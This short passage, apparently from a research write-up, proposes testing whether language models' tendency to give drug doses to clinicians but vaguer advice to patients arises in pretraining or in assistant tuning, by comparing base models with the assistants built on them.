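Researchers could test the combined explanation by giving the three versions of each case to base models and to assistants made from them. They would have to write each version as the start of a document, since a base model may not treat it as a question. If the base models already gave doses to clinicians and vaguer advice to patients, the difference would come from pretraining, but if it appeared only in the assistants, it would come from tuning.
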